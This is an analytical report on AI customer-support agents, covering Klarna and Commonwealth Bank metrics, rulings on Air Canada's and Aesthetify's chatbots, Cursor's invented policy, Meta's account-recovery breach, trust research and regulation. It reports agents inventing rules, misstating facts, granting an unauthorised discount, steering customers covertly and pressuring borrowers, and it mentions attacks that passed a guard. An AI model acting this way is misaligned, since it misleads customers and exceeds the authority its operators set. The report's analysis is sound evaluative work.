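Klarna, a Swedish payments company, owns a bank supervised by Sweden's financial regulator. It launched an AI assistant in February 2024 and announced the same month that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). Average conversations took two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, which Klarna presented as a sign of fewer errors.

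Each of these figures has more than one possible explanation. Conversations can get shorter because the agent is faster, because it handles the easy questions, or because customers give up sooner. Counting repeat inquiries also misses errors that take weeks to appear, and the assistant had been running for only a few weeks.

In May 2025, a Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive, a trade publication, that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had reduced repeat issues by 25%. All three figures match those from the launch, when the reported fall from 11 minutes to two was also a reduction of 82%. Performance may have stayed the same for 15 months, or Klarna may have been repeating its first measurements.

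That same month, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human, and was testing a new way of employing support staff in a pilot with two workers (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). His account is narrower than the claim that the AI failed, though the interview is often cited as proof of it. Klarna still used a few thousand outsourced human workers, so the assistant had never replaced human support altogether.

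Klarna kept using the assistant and, by November 2025, estimated that it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved the company $60 million, according to a later CX Dive report. The staffing figure depends on an assumption about how long human workers would have taken to handle the same chats, and it doesn't measure whether the assistant's answers were right.

Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, points out that customer service and operations costs in Klarna's accounts fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant launched. They fell to $203 million in 2024. The yearly drop was therefore no larger after the launch than before it. Costs might have risen without the assistant, but the totals alone can't show how much it saved.

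### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Lee in the news site The Nightly. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union accused the bank of withholding its call volumes and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

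The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told the technology publication Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the workers and let them choose whether to stay. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

The bank's claim and the union's could both be true, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while total calls rise for other reasons. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, according to a 2026 report, so 2,000 a week is less than 1% of the total, and ordinary variation could easily hide a reduction of that size. To measure the bot's effect, the bank would have to estimate how many calls its staff would have received without it, for example by giving the bot to a random half of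 callers.

The reversal is evidence that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, and that the number of calls a bot handles is a poor basis for deciding staffing levels. These statements do not show that the bot gave customers wrong answers.

The bank has since expanded its use of AI. It reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 "were resolved end to end within the messaging channel". In August, chief executive Matt Comyn told investors that virtual messaging now handled 86% of conversations from start to finish, according to the transcript of Commonwealth Bank's *Full Year Results Briefing* (2026).

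Neither statement makes clear how the bank counts a customer who gives up on messaging and phones instead. If the bank counts only messaging contacts, she may appear among the resolved cases. The new system covers both voice and messaging, so the bank should be able to link her two contacts and publish a figure for all channels.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. The system answers simple questions automatically, follows a fixed procedure for regulated matters such as fraud disputes, and transfers customers to specialists if they seem vulnerable. A high overall rate could therefore come mostly from simple questions, and it doesn't measure how often disputes go wrong.

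### The figures that firms rarely publish

Firms rarely publish how often their agents harm customers or keep cases they should have handed over, or how results differ between customer groups. Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's figures cover none of these.

ByteDance, a partial exception, had people check live conversations daily after it launched its new model. Gao and colleagues report serious business risks in fewer than 0.05% of these conversations and false or unsupported statements in fewer than 10%. In a million conversations, those limits would allow up to 500 with serious risks and 100,000 with false or unsupported statements. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 conversations without a case.

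ByteDance's definition of serious risks also reflects the company's interests. It includes overpromising, which can hurt customers, but also inappropriately admitting that the platform is liable. A bank needs a separate count of harm to customers, such as lost money, missed deadlines and missing notices.

Complaint statistics from regulators and ombudsmen could provide an outside check if each complaint record included whether an AI agent had handled the contact. Customers may not know, so the firm would have to supply this from its logs. Comparing complaint rates would also require the total number of contacts handled by AI agents and by human workers. If an agent draws 300 complaints from a million contacts and human workers draw 100 from 200,000, the agent has more complaints but a lower complaint rate, 0.03% against 0.05%.

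That comparison would still be unfair if the workers received the harder cases, including those the agent had already mishandled. The record should therefore list every worker and AI agent that handled a case, and comparisons should be between requests of the same type.

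## Reported failures and what courts made of them

A customer who cannot resolve a complaint with a firm can go to a court, a consumer organisation or the press. Few cases get that far, but those that do often leave documents showing what the AI agent did and how the firm responded.

### Wrong advice on a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

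Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

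The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose by. Moffatt had to prove five things, and the tribunal accepted all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
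- Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.
- Moffatt lost money by it, and would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The well-known claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's summary of this argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never filed them. A firm that filed clear terms in evidence might do better.

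The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The decision is a modest precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal scholars that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it a small extension of existing law on pre-programmed tools.

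It is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the refund policy as the chatbot's fabrication, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the wrong answer may have been an outdated script. The ruling would apply either way, but the fix would differ, because a firm can correct a script once, whereas a language model may later give a different wrong answer.

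### An invented rule at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI tool for programmers, noticed that switching computers logged them out. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI agent, which cited a rule that Cursor did not have. According to eWeek, Sam said the logouts were intentional, because limiting each subscription to one device was "a core security feature".

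The reply reached Reddit, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and confirmed that customers could use several machines. The real cause appears to have been a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. It arose on slow connections. Anysphere fixed it, refunded the user who raised the issue, and began labelling AI replies to support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

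Sam's answer did more damage than an ordinary wrong answer because it presented a fault as a policy. Customers who believe a fault is intentional have no reason to report it again. If a bank's agent explained a duplicate charge as a "standard verification fee", the bank could lose its best chance of learning about the problem.

The new label would not have stopped Sam from inventing the rule, though it might have made customers doubt it sooner.

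### A clinic whose correct data was no defence

The clearest ruling from 2026 concerns health services. Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that booked appointments and answered patients' questions. Asked about the company's two managing directors, both doctors, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They held no such title. Aesthetify did not dispute this but argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot wrote.

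The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under Germany's law on unfair competition, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the website had never described the managing directors as specialists. It had at some point advertised specialist titles for other doctors at the company, some of whom had since left. The chatbot may have attached those titles to the wrong people, but this is a guess.

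The court held that Aesthetify would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The law firm Härting writes in *A chatbot gone astray* that the chatbot's answers count as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify has to stop the false statements but owes no damages, because the consumer organisation asked for an injunction. The judgment was not final as of June. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements is new.

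The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares the Hamm case with another case and sees early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. But the Air Canada and Hamm rulings treat a company's precautions differently. Negligent misrepresentation depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so Air Canada might have had a defence if it could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, though the tribunal did not say how much testing would have been enough. Such proof would not have helped in the Hamm case, because the court considered only whose statement it was and whether it misled people.

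Firms also can't count on customers to check what a chatbot tells them. Air Canada pointed out that its chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to compare one part of a website with another. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google in June 2026 about its AI search summaries.

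### Instagram accounts opened to strangers

In the cases so far, the chatbots only gave wrong information. The largest documented failure of an agent that could take actions happened at Meta, whose support assistant helped strangers take over Instagram accounts. Meta is not regulated the way a bank is, but banks, phone companies and insurers also want to automate password resets for locked-out customers.

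*Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta announced the assistant in March 2026. Customers who had lost access to an account could ask it to email them a password reset link. It should have sent the link only to an address already on the account, but it also sent links to other addresses. A stranger could therefore gain access to someone else's account by asking, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

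Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the two addresses. If that is right, the failure was in the software around the model, which did not enforce a simple rule, and not in the model's judgment.

The breach affected 20,225 people and lasted from 17 April until Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). A single fault therefore exposed about 460 accounts a day for 44 days. Meta treats its counts as upper limits because some people who used the links may have been the accounts' real owners. The start date is less certain. Hackers' messages seen by the news site 404 Media, and cited by Tangermann, suggest that the weakness had existed for several months.

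Intruders could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details, and reached linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that 404 Media and TechCrunch first reported the hacks. Meta says it discovered them the day before TechCrunch's article.

Meta switched off the assistant and cancelled all outstanding links on the day it discovered the problem. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review account recovery on its other platforms. According to Maine's record, Meta formally notified customers on 19 June, nearly three weeks after the discovery, although Instagram had reportedly sent some of them password-reset notices in early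 June.

### Which guardrails would have helped

In February 2026, a Reddit user wrote that a UK shop's AI chat assistant had created an 80% discount and offered it to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal post, uses the story to argue that established principles on how businesses act through their agents should also apply to chatbots. The story rests on one anonymous post, so it is a useful example of a risk but weak evidence that the event happened.

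| Case | Limit on authority | Escalation | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada: wrong statement of a rule | No help, because the chatbot changed no records | Doubtful, because Moffatt also phoned an employee | Could identify other customers who got the same answer |
| Cursor: invented rule | No help | Probably, if the agent had to hand over whenever it found no written rule | Could identify everyone who heard about the false rule |
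| Aesthetify: false qualifications | No help | Unlikely, because the question looked harmless | Could identify the patients it misled |
| Instagram: access for the wrong person | Yes, a working check of the address | Possibly, though people also fall for false stories | Could have revealed the fault within a day |
| UK shop: unauthorised discount | Would block the discount but not the promise | Probably, if large discounts needed a person's approval | Could settle what the agent offered |

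Limits on authority would have prevented the case with the most victims but none of the first three. Similarly, the attacks that got past the gate in the LEANGUARD experiments did their harm through what the agent wrote.

For statements about rules, the most promising control is to have software display the firm's approved text instead of an agent's paraphrase. Air Canada already had the correct text on its website. Aesthetify could have stored a list of each doctor's qualifications. Cursor had no rule to display, so the agent needed to tell the customer it had no answer and pass the question to a person. This would send more questions to staff needlessly, but a person who received several reports of the same unexplained logout would probably have suspected a fault.

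At Meta, a simple program that checked the logs each night for links sent to addresses not on the account could have raised the alarm after the first one. According to the company, the system should have rejected every request for such a link. The records seem to have been good enough for the clean-up, because Meta could list the accounts involved and break the total down by state.

Logging matters to the customer too. The main evidence against Air Canada was a screenshot that Moffatt had happened to keep. A customer who speaks to a voice agent has no screenshot, and without the firm's recording she would have only her own account of the call as evidence.

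### What case reports can and cannot show

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and can also show how it happened, which is often more useful to another firm than a benchmark score. For example, any bank that lets an agent reset passwords can test now for the fault that occurred at Meta.

Case reports don't show how often agents fail. Nobody outside Air Canada knows how many travellers got the same answer as Moffatt, or how many got a correct one. Even the count of 20,225 Instagram accounts doesn't give a failure rate, because Meta has not said how many people the assistant helped regain access to their own accounts.

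These cases also don't show whether human workers do better, since employees' mistakes are seldom newsworthy enough to be reported. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 for each flight. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on claims made after travel, so the employee may have missed a chance to correct the chatbot. The tribunal itself made two $10 errors in its itemised figures, both at Moffatt's expense, and should have awarded damages of $670.88.

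A failure becomes public only if the customer notices it, can prove it and has the energy to pursue it. Moffatt spent 15 months on an $880 claim. Cursor's customers were programmers, who quickly share problems online. The bank customer in the disputed-payment example wouldn't notice the failure, because nobody told them about the letter. Most people who gave up because they couldn't reach a human wouldn't produce a public case either, since they may have no false statement to quote. Public cases therefore tend to be errors that are visible, embarrassing and easy to describe, and they rarely include the missing notices and skipped checks that were most common in the CXBENCH results.

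Firms also settle many complaints privately. None of these five cases involves a bank, an insurer, an energy supplier or a phone company, but this is not evidence that their agents make fewer mistakes.

Cases can also change as people retell them. A Fortune article about Cursor cites the head of a security company, who lists Klarna as another example and says it changed course because of complaints about invented answers. Klarna's chief executive instead attributed the change to too much focus on cost.

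### How complete the incident databases are

Two public databases include failures of support agents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and lists the Cursor case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs an incident monitor that covers the Hamm ruling under the title *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026). That entry has an AI-written summary that wrongly describes the doctors as liable, when the defendant was their company. Researchers should therefore check the original documents.

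There appears to be no published estimate of the share of support-agent failures that either database captures. Researchers could estimate it roughly from the overlap between the two, a method biologists use to count animals. If one database held 60 such incidents, the other held 40, and 24 were in both, the second would contain 40% of the incidents in the first. If the two collected incidents independently, the second would also contain about 40% of all incidents, so the total would be about 100.

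The true total would almost certainly be higher. Both databases depend heavily on incidents that attracted public attention, so they overlap more than independent collections would, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. The method also can't count failures that could not have entered either database, such as an error that no customer noticed.

The Instagram case has an official count because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. Those laws did not require Air Canada to count the travellers who got wrong advice about fares, or Anysphere to count the customers who read about a rule that didn't exist.

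## What customers say and how they behave

A bank can also ask its customers whether they trust its support agent. An agent is trustworthy if it gives correct answers, follows the required steps and stays within its limits. Customers usually can't observe these things, so their answers may show far more or far less trust than the agent deserves.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask an agent whether they still have time to dispute a payment. All of them do, but the agent tells 50 that they are too late. If half of those 50 check with a human worker, the other 25 lose their claims. If the bank then gives the agent a warmer voice and only five of the 50 check, 45 lose their claims. The agent is as accurate as before, but 20 more customers lose their money because they trust it more.

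Too little trust also does harm, for example when a customer doesn't believe a correct answer and waits half an hour on the phone to hear it again. Trust is well placed when customers accept the agent's answers on subjects where it is nearly always right and check them where it often makes mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this appropriate reliance and describes two opposite attitudes that can prevent it: algorithm aversion, where people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes, and algorithm appreciation, where they prefer the machine's advice.

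### What UK consumers told the FCA

One in five UK adults is open to AI making financial decisions for them, according to Mills. The figure comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, for which the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 people online in April 2026. All of them had a day-to-day bank account, as 98% of UK adults do. Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability.

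Yonder showed each person one of five imaginary services, in three versions with increasing autonomy. In the first version of the insurance service, for example, the AI only reviewed policies and made suggestions. In the second, it could renew or switch a policy if the customer approved each time, and in the third it could do so alone, under instructions set in advance. After each version, Yonder asked people how likely they would be to use "something like this" if it were available now.

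| Share who would definitely or probably use it | AI suggests | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Financially vulnerable | 46% | 35% | 28% |
| Household income under £15,000 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Aged 75 and over | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| Ethnic minority | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| White | 32% | 27% | 17% |

The "one in five" figure is the 20% in the first row. Only 4% would definitely use the most autonomous version, and 68% probably or definitely would not use it. Willingness also depended on the task. At that level of autonomy, 24% would let the AI manage their insurance, but only 16% would let it move money between their accounts.

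These questions are about AI that works for the customer, looking for better deals and acting on her instructions, whereas a bank's support agent works for the bank and the customer did not choose it. Someone could want one and distrust the other. The survey's trust questions covered general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they don't measure trust in support agents either.

People's trust in those tools was selective. While 57% trusted them to explain things clearly, only 20% trusted them to admit when they don't know something and 16% to avoid giving misleading information. That caution seems justified, given how often some leading models guess. Many respondents also worried about protection and control. 67% were concerned that AI would leave them unprotected if something went wrong, and 59% that they would lose control over their money. (The FCA counts any answer from 5 to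 7 on a seven-point scale as "very / highly concerned", which probably includes some fairly mild worries.)

About a fifth of consumers use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. The FCA calls these users "uncritical". Of this group, 51% would use AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of more sceptical regular users. Customers have no formal way to complain if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool goes wrong, but 39% of uncritical users thought they did, compared with 18% of the sceptics. Mills calls this risk "unprotected reliance".

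When given a list of 12 things that might make them more likely to use AI in financial services, 24% of consumers answered "none of the above". The FCA also reports that nothing would persuade these consumers, but something that wasn't on the list might.

### Customer service surveys and real choices

Gartner (2026), a consultancy that advises customer service managers, asked more directly about service in a February and March survey of 3,566 consumers and business customers. Of those surveyed, 87% said access to a human is essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. These figures deserve less weight than the FCA's because Gartner's announcement doesn't give the exact questions or explain how it recruited the customers.

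Gartner also found that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot in their most recent contact if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one. Gartner attributes the gap to past bad experiences. However, many of the 49% may have contacted companies that offered no chatbot, so the figures can't show how many customers avoided one that was available.

Customers have reasons to avoid chatbots. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent service contact. Chatbots had solved the problem in 34% to 42% of cases and human workers in 79% to 87%. But more than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who spoke to a person. Memory may exaggerate these differences, and the two groups may have had different problems.

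The researchers then ran experiments in which participants' choices affected how long they waited. Participants could queue for a human worker, who always solved the problem, or go straight to a chatbot, which might fail and send them to the queue. Each participant made 33 such choices and had to sit through three of them, picked at random, before getting paid. In one typical choice, the human option took 40 seconds, while the chatbot option took an average of 30 seconds, with the chatbot solving three problems in four.

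When the chatbot was faster on average, 10% to 70% of participants still chose the live agent. Most of this reluctance remained when the researchers removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" and made the two options look the same. Participants disliked being transferred and not knowing how long they would wait. The labels lowered chatbot use by up to another ten percentage points, but this effect was significant only when waits were longer.

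When the human and chatbot options differed only in labels and pictures, people had no detectable preference. In one test, 56 of 113 chose the human, and in another, 49 of 100 did. This conflicts with the FCA's survey, in which 42% named a preference for speaking to a human as one of their main barriers to using AI for their finances. It is consistent with Gartner's 87%, because people who don't mind who solves their problem may still want a person available in case the chatbot can't.

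These participants risked only seconds of their time. According to the published version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, people used the chatbot less when the stakes were higher and when the human option was more realistic. A bank therefore can't assume that customers disputing $240 will be as indifferent as these participants were.

### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

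*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) shows that firms have a commercial reason to hide their AI. In this field experiment, more than 6,200 customers received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers did, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it identified itself at the start. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

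The calls offered customers a loan renewal they hadn't asked for. Some of those who declined may have been better off without the loan, so the fall in sales doesn't show that disclosure harmed customers.

A later field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a freight platform's voice chatbot. Telling drivers at the start that the caller was a chatbot made them about 11% less likely to respond. The two studies measured different things, and a driver who might get work from the call has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving a sales pitch.

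Hiding whether a customer is dealing with a machine or a person may backfire when the customer has a complaint. *Chatbots in Disguise* describes laboratory experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform. Participants dealt with a chatbot, an agent based on ChatGPT, a human, or a partner whose identity they were not told. Satisfaction fell only in the last group, whose members also behaved more strategically.

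Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't tell a customer what it is trying to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure in July with UK participants, who talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Some saw an "AI-generated" label, and others saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them. The notice made the chatbot less persuasive.

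Even explicit warnings can fail to inform customers. In an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards certain products, mostly without their noticing. One group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. After a full explanation of the manipulation, sales of the promoted products fell by 5 percentage points in this group, about as much as in the groups that had received no warning. This suggests that people had learned little from the warning.

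Here again, customers' stated concerns are a poor guide to their behavior. In the FCA survey, 63% of respondents were concerned that AI would recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than customers, but shoppers who share that concern may still not notice when it happens. Labeling a chat "AI assistant" would do little to protect a bank customer if the agent tried to talk her out of a dispute.

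A bank that wants customers to know they are talking to an AI shouldn't rely on the model to tell them. Its software can announce this at the start of every contact, whether or not the law requires it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that the rate at which AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked varies substantially between models and between text and voice. *RealityTest* (2026) includes a scenario in which a bank's agent discusses an unrecognised charge, sometimes under the instruction "Never say you are AI."

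### Whether a human-like manner misleads people

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the United States used a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech. They rated its information as more accurate when they also heard it spoken. They rated answers that used "I" instead of "the system" as more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts tested. Reading an answer aloud doesn't make it more likely to be right, so the extra trust was misplaced. The experiment measured only ratings, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

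The truck drivers' behaviour changed as well when the voice chatbot used interjections and filler words. Conversations were 25% longer, and drivers were 10% more likely to say they would accept an order. They also told the chatbot more. Xu, Dai and Yan see this as an improvement and a sign of greater trust, and the platform has been adopting the design. In a support call, a customer who says more may help the agent find the right payment, but she may also reveal things the bank doesn't need to know.

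Making an AI agent imitate people doesn't always make customers more satisfied. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined chatting with an AI representative about an online order or a similar request. They were less satisfied when it began with small talk about the flu season, apparently because the chat felt awkward.

Before choosing a voice for its agent, a bank could test whether a warm one makes customers less likely to notice errors. It could pay volunteers to ask a test agent about invented accounts, plant some wrong answers, and compare how many people catch them with a plain voice and with a warm one. If the warm voice gets better ratings but fewer people catch the errors, it is leading people to trust answers they shouldn't.

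### After something goes wrong

An apology seems to be less effective from an AI than the same words from a person. *When customers know it's AI*, a 2025 experiment, compared how humans and language models communicate with customers after a service failure. Participants who knew they were dealing with an AI saw its expressions of empathy as inauthentic. Those with more experience of generative AI were more critical, which suggests that customers won't simply get used to such apologies.

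Customers may rate an AI agent lower because they know it is AI, rather than because of its wording. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice from either a person or a language model, labelled either "human" or "AI". They rated the model's texts higher for understanding the other person's situation, with an average of 4.17 compared with 3.50 for texts by people. But advice labelled as AI scored lower for emotional empathy, 3.08 compared with 3.41, whoever had actually written it. The effect of the label was small, but it might partly explain why Alibaba's customers gave the agent lower ratings even in chats where repeat contacts didn't rise, if they realised it was AI.

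An explanation can restore customers' trust even when the firm hasn't earned it. Cursor's agent gave customers a clear but false reason for their logouts. It is safer for an agent to admit when it can't solve a problem. In one of their experiments, Kagan and colleagues compared a chatbot that did this with one that always proposed a solution, right or wrong. People chose the first chatbot more often when waits were short, but not significantly more often when waits were longer.

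A handover to a human worker can fix the problem. But customers prefer warm transfers, which are more seamless, to cold ones, in which they have to start again (*Customer Service Operations*, 2026). The longer people had to queue after the chatbot failed, the less often they chose it in the first place. Kagan and colleagues therefore suggest moving customers whom the chatbot has failed up the queue.

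### Customers in difficulty

Customers in difficulty don't all feel the same about AI. In the FCA survey, financially vulnerable people were more open than average to AI that acts alone, while people in the poorest households were less open. Some customers may prefer a machine when they are embarrassed. Among AI users, 31% agreed that greater use of AI would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person. But 59% of all respondents were concerned about losing the chance to discuss their needs with a real person.

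The best evidence on how people in debt behave comes from the Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers. Choi and colleagues found that, in the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was an AI. Those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word than those who promised a human. Conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter, although borrowers were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds.

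Choi and colleagues measured how much the lender collected but didn't measure how the borrowers fared. If a borrower said she had no money, the AI might suggest that she borrow from family or friends. A borrower who resisted that pressure may have kept the money for rent or may just have run up late fees. The AI was also badly equipped to notice distress. In about 22% of its calls, there was a long silence, and the AI then recited its closing lines and ended the call. Many of those borrowers had probably just put the phone down, but a scripted caller can't tell them from someone too upset to speak.

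Having a choice between a person and an AI seems to matter for people who are upset. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared live conversations with a human listener and with an AI, using data from 944 people in two studies. The AI did better only among people who had chosen it. Participants in these studies wanted emotional support, whereas a widow closing her husband's account also needs the bank to get the paperwork right. The result is still a reason to offer her a person at the start instead of waiting for software to detect that she is upset.

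The customers who trust AI most may even be the ones it serves worst. People from ethnic minorities in the UK were more than twice as likely as white people to accept AI that acts alone (38% compared with 17%). In the American tests with human participants, the agent succeeded less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. These findings come from different countries and concern different uses of AI, and the UK gap may partly reflect age, since younger people are more willing to accept such AI. Still, a bank could not conclude from high trust among one group of customers that its agent served them well.

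There is very little other evidence. There appear to be no experiments on how disabled or recently bereaved customers fare with an AI support agent. Online surveys leave out people who can't get online, and Yonder's quotas for internet ability can only partly correct for that. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, the charity's submission to Mills, warns of discrimination built into AI decisions and of too few ways to seek redress, but it doesn't measure how often either happens.

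Firms may not be collecting the missing evidence. James Towner of the outsourcing company ArvatoConnect told Retail Banker International that, in its research, over 75% of finance leaders thought their AI plans might shut out vulnerable people. He said only a quarter test their systems against realistic cases of vulnerability and build clear routes to a human. ArvatoConnect has a commercial interest in the subject, and his comment doesn't give the number of leaders surveyed.

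A bank already knows who some of these customers are, because they have reported a death, agreed a repayment plan or asked for large-print letters. With suitable privacy protections, it could follow their cases to the end and compare the results with those of other customers who made the same kind of request. The comparison would also include people who gave up politely and never filled in a survey.

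## What regulators ask for and who checks

A bank can generally launch a support agent without first proving to a regulator that the agent's error rate is below a set figure. In their official texts, authorities in the UK, the EU, Singapore and the United States mostly ask for fair treatment, disclosure and oversight, and leave the firm to decide how much testing is enough. Utah is a partial exception. It lets companies try AI in medical care under agreements with numeric benchmarks, and widens the AI's authority in stages.

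### Which texts are binding

The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 explains consumer law but is not itself law. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers, even if it bought the agent from a supplier.

The guidance tells firms to disclose that they use AI, train the agent to comply with the law, monitor it and fix faults quickly. Firms must not mislead customers through what an agent says or leaves out, so a missing notice could be a breach. Someone with suitable experience should also review conversations regularly and, for refunds, check whether the agent applied the right time limits and amounts.

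The CMA advises firms to tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect the customers' decisions. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act goes further and requires suppliers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change that date.

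The most important binding regimes in UK finance are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals accountable for parts of the business. Mills concluded in July 2026 that both remain sound but become harder to apply as AI does more on its own. A manager must be able to show that she took reasonable steps to prevent a failure, which is difficult if the agent depends on a supplier's model that changes without her involvement.

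Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's board, none of which binds firms:

- review how general-purpose AI tools influence financial decisions from outside the FCA's remit
- coordinate more closely with other authorities
- monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt the rules
- expand the FCA's AI Lab
- set up a framework for agents that act for consumers
- use AI in the FCA's own supervision
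- develop a free, trusted AI service for financial guidance

The third, which is the most relevant to support agents, asks the FCA to make firms show that their controls work, with tests that continue after launch and alarms if an agent moves outside its expected limits. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review its remit within three to six months and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. The firm expected both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

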